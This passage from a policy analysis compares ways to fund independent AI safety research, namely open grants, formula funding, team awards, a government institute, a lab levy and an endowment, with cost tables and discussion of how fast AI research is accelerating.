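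Computing and pay make the research expensive. The think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) notes that training a large AI model costs far more than a standard NIH grant, which it puts at about $600,000 a year. Good safety researchers can also earn much more at a frontier lab. If one researcher costs £300,000 a year including computing, £5 million supports about 17 people for a year, but at £600,000 each it supports only eight.

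Safety researchers also depend on the labs' cooperation, whereas a corn breeder can grow corn without asking a seed company. None of the funding designs below removes that dependence, though some give researchers more freedom to work on models that anyone can download.

### Whether a ten-year commitment still makes sense

The field also changes within months. The best evidence of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Their main measure, an index of model abilities that combines many benchmarks, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

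The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 once METR includes models from other labs. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which theoretical alignment work seldom has.

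At 1.9 times the old pace, a three-year grant covers as much progress as nearly six years did before, and a ten-year commitment covers as much as 19 years did. At 1.4 times, the figures are about four and 14 years.

On one view, faster AI research makes ten-year commitments obsolete. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the study, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reaches a similar conclusion about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve their successors with little human help. The article also quotes Benjamin Todd's forecast that Anthropic's Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If that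 is right, results that arrive in 2036 will come too late for the decisions they were meant to inform, and AI systems may by then do ten years of research in a few months. A funder with £1 billion who believes this should spend about £333 million a year for three years instead of £100 million a year for ten.

The other view is that forecasts of the field have been too poor to show reliably when long-term research will stop mattering. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whom Mowshowitz cites, underestimated this year's pace, expecting AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Mowshowitz is very pessimistic, but he also allows that the estimates could be wrong, that bottlenecks could appear, or that the labs could stop or be forced to. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports METR's estimate alongside calls from Anthropic's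 chief executive for a slower pace.

Funding a team for too short a time is a worse mistake than funding it for too long. If a funder promises ten years and the world changes in two, it can ask the same people to work on something else. But if it promises three years and the problem lasts fifteen, the team will have broken up by the time it is needed. A world in which AI does most AI research would also need outsiders already in place who can check that research.

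Much of the disagreement disappears once a funder decides how long to support a team separately from how long to fix its project. Fast progress is a good reason not to fix a project for ten years, and METR's figures make even three years look long for an evaluation of one generation of models. But fast progress is a much weaker reason not to support a team for ten years if the team may change its topic. A funder wary of committing for that long could use a rolling commitment, confirming one more year of funding each year so that a team always has five years of money ahead of it. With a budget of £100 million a year, the funder would have £500 million promised at any moment, and staff would get five years' notice of closure.

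### Spending £100 million a year

Suppose a funder has £100 million a year for safety research outside the labs, roughly an eighth of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. It could spend the money in six ways:

- **Open grants:** three-year grants for stated projects.
- **Formula:** money shared among 20 accredited centres, half equally and half by number of researchers.
- **Team awards:** seven-year awards to people or teams, with 70% of the money going to renewals.
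- **Government institute:** a single public body with its own staff.
- **Levy:** £50 million from frontier labs, matched by £50 million of public money. An independent board spends half on five-year core grants to centres and half on three-year open calls.
- **Endowment:** £2.5 billion invested, with 4% paid out each year after investment fees.

The calculation assumes that indirect costs take £20 million under every design, including the formula. That is 25% of direct costs, the old agricultural rate. It also assumes that an application costs 3% of the sum requested, including reviewers' time, as in the British survey, and that one applicant in ten wins an open call. Where a funder reviews an institution's past work instead, the calculation assumes that the review costs 4% of the money, the upper figure for Britain's Research Excellence Framework.

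With open grants, the funder awards £100 million of new grants a year in a steady state. At a 10% success rate, applicants request £1 billion and spend £30 million worth of time applying. With team awards, newcomers request £300 million, receive £30 million, and spend £9 million worth of time applying. Existing teams request £100 million in renewals, receive £70 million, and spend £3 million worth of time applying.

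| Design | Applications and reviews | Left for research | Assured support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grants | £30m | £50m | 3 years |
| Formula | £4m | £76m | Eligibility for 7 years, the sum for 1 |
| Team awards | £12m | £68m | 7 years |
| Government institute | £4m | £76m | Up to 4 years, if ministers keep to their plan |
| Levy | £17m | £63m | 5 years for centres, 3 for projects |
| Endowment | £4m | £76m | No end date, but the sum follows the markets |

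Applicants' employers bear most of the cost of applying, and a nonprofit has to cover it out of its other grants.

Open competition leaves £50 million for research, compared with £76 million under a formula, so the projects reviewers pick must be 52% better per pound to make up the difference. Projects funded through team awards need to be only 12% better, and those funded through the levy 21%. Competent reviewers could plausibly manage 12%. A 52% improvement looks ambitious given the evidence on how little reviewers agree, although in a field with many weak applicants the best projects may be far better than the average.

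The results depend heavily on the success rate. Open grants leave £67 million for research at the British research councils' success rate of 23%, but £30 million at grantmaking.ai's 6%. A short first stage could save nearly as much as a higher success rate. If it takes a quarter of the work of a full proposal and eliminates seven applicants in eight, as the Alignment Project's did, the £30 million cost of applying falls to about £11 million, and open grants leave slightly more for research than team awards do.

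Team awards have a similar weakness. If only 5% of newcomers succeed, applications cost £21 million and £59 million is left. A seven-year award is also a bigger prize than a three-year grant, so applicants may work harder to win it. The table uses the same application cost for both, 3% of the sum requested, but nobody has tested this figure for seven-year awards.

If universities charged 50% on top of direct costs for indirect costs, roughly the rate the Bush administration's proposal would have allowed, they would take £33 million instead of £20 million, leaving open grants with £37 million for research. Not all of the money universities take covers real research costs. Huffman and colleagues report that central administrations commonly keep half or more of it, that the rest goes to the college and department, and that the researchers who won the grant seldom get any.

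The assured periods are counted from the day of the award. Once a programme is in a steady state, the average three-year grant has 18 months left and the average seven-year team award has three and a half years left. A seven-year team with a 70% chance of renewal each time has about an even chance of keeping its award beyond 14 years.

### Project grants and awards to teams

With open grants, the funder chooses the topic of each call and reviewers choose among the proposals. The money stops after three years, so failed projects end without anyone having to close them, but successful projects end too.

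A new Australian proposal took 38 working days, so scientists would have to lead about three a year to spend nearly half their time writing grants, as IFP claims the best ones do. That can't be typical, but even one a year is a heavy burden on the few people who can lead an alignment team.

Open grants are vulnerable to capture by people inside the field. Few senior researchers understand alignment well enough to judge proposals about it, and many of them have trained or employed the applicants. A funder may have no expert reviewers unless it includes those with connections to applicants, but it may then keep supporting one group and its preferred approach.

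A long award to a team leaves the agenda with the team and moves the hard decision to the renewal date. IFP worked out a version of this design in its proposal for "X-Labs", 25 independent research organisations that the US government would fund at $10 million to $50 million a year each for seven years. There would be four kinds of award:

- **X01:** open-ended basic science.
- **X02:** a defined bottleneck, such as a missing dataset or tool.
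- **X03:** organisations that pass money on to early ideas.
- **X04:** planning grants of $1 million to $3 million over two years or so.

A small group of expert reviewers would look mainly at a team's vision and its ability to carry it out.

IFP wants X-Labs to use AI for science rather than to make AI safe, but their categories would suit safety research well. A long theoretical programme could be an X01, and a library of secret test questions could be an X02. But the sums are large for this field. At about $1.33 to the pound, £100 million a year would pay for 13 of the smallest labs or two of the largest.

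Under IFP's plan, no more than 70% of labs could win a second term, so at least eight of the 25 would lose their funding even if all of them had done well. The cap prevents the same labs from holding the funding permanently, which is a real danger with long awards. But it also gives labs in their sixth year a reason not to help each other, because sharing a promising test could help a rival win renewal. Sharing methods quickly matters a lot in safety research, so a fixed standard that any number of teams could meet would probably do less harm than a cap, provided the funder was willing to turn down teams that didn't meet it.

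The National Science Foundation has already launched its own version, with up to $1.5 billion. When the foundation first proposed it under the name Tech Labs, Caleb Watney, a co-founder of IFP, told the American Institute of Physics that the size and flexibility of the awards were key. Adam Russell, who runs the programme, described it as a chance to bet on teams instead of projects (Ruiz, 2026, *A New Model for Science Funding*). He also argued that a funder facing an unpredictable future should try many mechanisms, because perfecting one assumes that you know exactly what you want. Every winning team starts with a trial of about nine months, in which it must make some technical progress and work out what kind of organisation it should be.

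The trial is a cheap way to end failing projects early, and a safety funder could copy it. A funder that gave 20 teams £500,000 each for nine months and then kept the best ten would spend £10 million to learn things about the teams that no proposal could show. The milestones that follow the trial suit safety research less well. A team building a microscope can say what it should have finished by year three, but a theorist asked for milestones will be tempted to choose easy ones. NSF's topics have also been outside AI safety so far. In September, it opened a call on AI for physical systems.

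In the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, Daniel Correa defends the programme against objections, including university scientists' fear that it will take money from ordinary grants. He replies that it uses about 2% of the foundation's research budget, all from the part of the agency that Congress created for such experiments. The fear had some basis, since *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, an earlier version of the idea, proposed to fund 20 labs with money reallocated from existing science budgets.

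Other critics worry that labs with so much independence won't be accountable to anyone. Pierre Azoulay, who led the study of Hughes investigators, has argued in *Science* that block-funded institutes don't get rid of bureaucracy and may concentrate patronage. Azoulay also argues that grants let scientists move between institutions and try several funders. This argument is weaker in AI safety, where one private funder supplies most of the money and applicants it rejects have few others to ask.

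### A formula and how centres could game it

With a formula, each centre sets its own agenda and the funder mostly just calculates each centre's share. In the example, every centre gets an equal share of £2.5 million, and a centre with 50 of the system's 1,000 researchers gets another £2.5 million. The total of £5 million is close to what American research centres get. NSF recently gave three new centres $90 million over five years, or $6 million a year each.

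Each researcher brings a centre roughly £50,000 a year, so directors have a reason to increase their researcher count. A centre could, for example, reclassify 25 of its managers, technicians and students as researchers.

| | Centre that reclassifies | Every other centre |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts honestly | £5.00m | £5.00m |
| One centre adds 25 names | £6.16m | £4.94m |
| All centres add 25 names | £5.00m | £5.00m |

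The centre gains £1.16 million a year without doing any more research, and each of the others loses about £60,000. The others soon do the same. Funding then returns to its original split, but the count no longer reflects how much research each centre does, and an honest centre would lose money.

Directors could also game the system without false labels. A centre gains from hiring anyone who costs less than about £47,500 a year, whether or not they do useful work. It could also split in two to claim a second equal share. With 21 centres, each equal share would fall to £2.38 million, but the two halves would together receive £7.26 million instead of £5 million.

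Other measures have the same problem. If the formula counts papers, researchers will cut one good paper into three, and AI tools make that easier. If it counts spending on computing, centres will run experiments they don't need. If it counts faults found in AI models, it would reward many trivial faults over one serious one. If it counts grants won elsewhere, the work of applying for grants comes back.

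A funder can limit the damage. If only a fifth of the money depended on the staff count, adding 25 names would bring in £460,000 instead of £1.16 million. Outsiders could check the count, and the formula could use a five-year average, so a sudden jump pays little at first. The safest option is to divide the money equally, but that gives a centre with eight researchers as much as one with eighty.

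Under a formula, it is hard to stop funding a failing centre. A centre loses its money only if it loses its accreditation, and the people best qualified to judge it work at the other 19 centres. They would probably be lenient because their own centres would be judged next. They would also have good reason to keep new centres out, since a 21st would reduce everyone's share. Formula funding is therefore the most likely to end up controlled by its recipients.

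The best-known plan to revive the land-grant model aims instead to train people in every region for work with AI. In *Abraham Lincoln set off an education revolution in 1862*, Hagerott, Harker and Krishnan (2025) propose a Digital-AI Land Grant Act, which would create a national network of universities and colleges to do this. The network would combine online and in-person teaching, hire staff faster and link leading universities and technology firms with poorer regional colleges. Taxes on technology and social media companies would pay for it, in what they call a "digital dividend".

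The plan is for education and includes no rule for dividing the money. Using it for safety research would spread a small supply of experts very thinly. If £100 million went equally to 50 states, each would get £2 million, enough for about seven researchers at £300,000 each. The plan's appeal for safety research is political, because a college in every state would give the programme supporters in every state, as the Hatch stations have. A funder could get some of that support by concentrating research in a few centres and paying colleges elsewhere to train evaluators to run the centres' tests and report the results.

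### A government institute

A government institute leaves as much of the budget for research as formula funding does, without 20 separate management teams. Ministers and the director set its agenda. Because the field can change within months, it helps that the institute can move staff to a new problem in a week.

IFP thinks that America's national laboratories, the closest existing equivalent, are powerful but slowed by bureaucracy and limited in the topics they cover, so it proposed independent awards. Its objection has some force for AI safety, where a public pay scale competes with frontier labs' offers.

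Governments seldom close such institutes for poor research and more often rename them. Russell, who helped set up the American one, told Ruiz that it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name since 2023. Renaming can let a weak institute survive for years, and it can also cause a strong one to lose its purpose.

A government that wants AI companies to invest in the country has a reason to avoid embarrassing them, and staff who hope to work at a lab later may also want to avoid this. A law could reduce both pressures by giving the institute the right to publish and its director a fixed term longer than a minister's. But Parliament could repeal the law, and the law would not affect a foreign government that controls access to the models.

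### A levy on the frontier labs

A search found no worked-out proposal for a levy reserved for AI safety research. The closest is the "digital dividend" proposed by Hagerott and colleagues, but its revenue would go to education. They compare it with taxes on gambling and alcohol. The comparison is odd for a programme meant to promote the use of AI, but it fits a levy for safety research rather well, because the industry creates the risk that the research would aim to reduce.

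If the labs covered by the levy spend £50 billion a year between them, a 0.1% charge would raise £50 million. A company the size of Anthropic, with operating expenses of about £9 billion last year, would pay about £9 million. The labs and a few donors started their voluntary AI Safety Fund with about $10 million, less than a sixth of what the levy would raise in one year.

The levy is the only design in which safety funding grows if AI progress speeds up because the labs are spending more. If their spending doubled, so would the levy and the public match, and the fund would have £200 million a year. But if investors lost patience and spending fell by a fifth, the fund would drop to £80 million, and the board would still have to honour its five-year grants. A reserve equal to one year's levy would cover the shortfall for two and a half years.

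Australian farmers accept their levy partly because the research makes them money. AI labs would get less back from research that might delay a product, so they would lobby over how the levy worked. They might ask to deduct spending on their own safety teams, but a lab with a £9 million bill could then describe £9 million of ordinary product work as safety and pay nothing. They might also ask for seats on the board. The board could waste money without the labs' knowledge of which problems are urgent, so it should hear from them in public, but only people with no job or shares in the industry should vote.

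The board can close a failing centre by not renewing its grant, but only Parliament can abolish the board if it fails. Economists would also object that labs may pass the cost of the levy on to their customers, though at 0.1% of spending the customers would hardly notice. A more serious objection is that one country's levy would fall mostly on foreign companies. Labs held their models back from British testers for 17 days when the White House asked them to, and a new tax on American companies could easily provoke another such request.

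### An endowment

Trustees set an endowment's agenda, and no minister, lab or donor can threaten its income. Of the six designs, only an endowment could promise a young researcher funding for an entire career. The drawback is that it needs £2.5 billion (about $3.3 billion) at the start, more than three times what Coefficient expects to commit this year.

A funder with only the £100 million a year would need nearly 18 years to save £2.5 billion at a 4% return after inflation, and researchers would get no money in the meantime. That is too long for anyone who takes METR's estimate seriously, so an endowment makes sense only for a donor who already has the capital, such as a lab founder whose shares have just become easy to sell.

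Even that donor has to weigh permanent funding against the larger payments possible if the £2.5 billion, earning the same 4%, were spent down to zero.

| How long the money lasts | Payment each year |
|---|---|
| For ever | £100m |
| 20 years | £184m |
| 10 years | £308m |

A donor who expects the next ten years to decide how safe AI will be would triple the research in those years by funding none afterward. Teams could still work on long problems, since a ten-year fund would last more than three times as long as a typical grant. If the donor was wrong about the timing, the money would be gone, but other people would have had ten years' notice to replace it.

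Markets make the income less steady than it looks. If the investments lost a fifth of their value, a strict 4% rule would cut the payout to £80 million. Trustees usually soften this by basing the payout on an average of past values. With a five-year average, the payout in the first year after the fall would be £96 million, giving the institutes time to adjust.

Trustees who held shares in Anthropic or OpenAI would have the same conflict of interest as donors who hold them, so trustees should sell such shares as soon as they can, even if that means missing a further rise in price.

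Outsiders cannot easily end an endowment that has gone stale. The trustees choose their successors, who tend to resemble them, and an institute with a guaranteed income can carry on with an approach that the rest of the field has abandoned. An outside review would show the trustees the problem but not force them to act. The founding document could require them to put an institute's funding out to open competition if two reviews in a row find its work poor.
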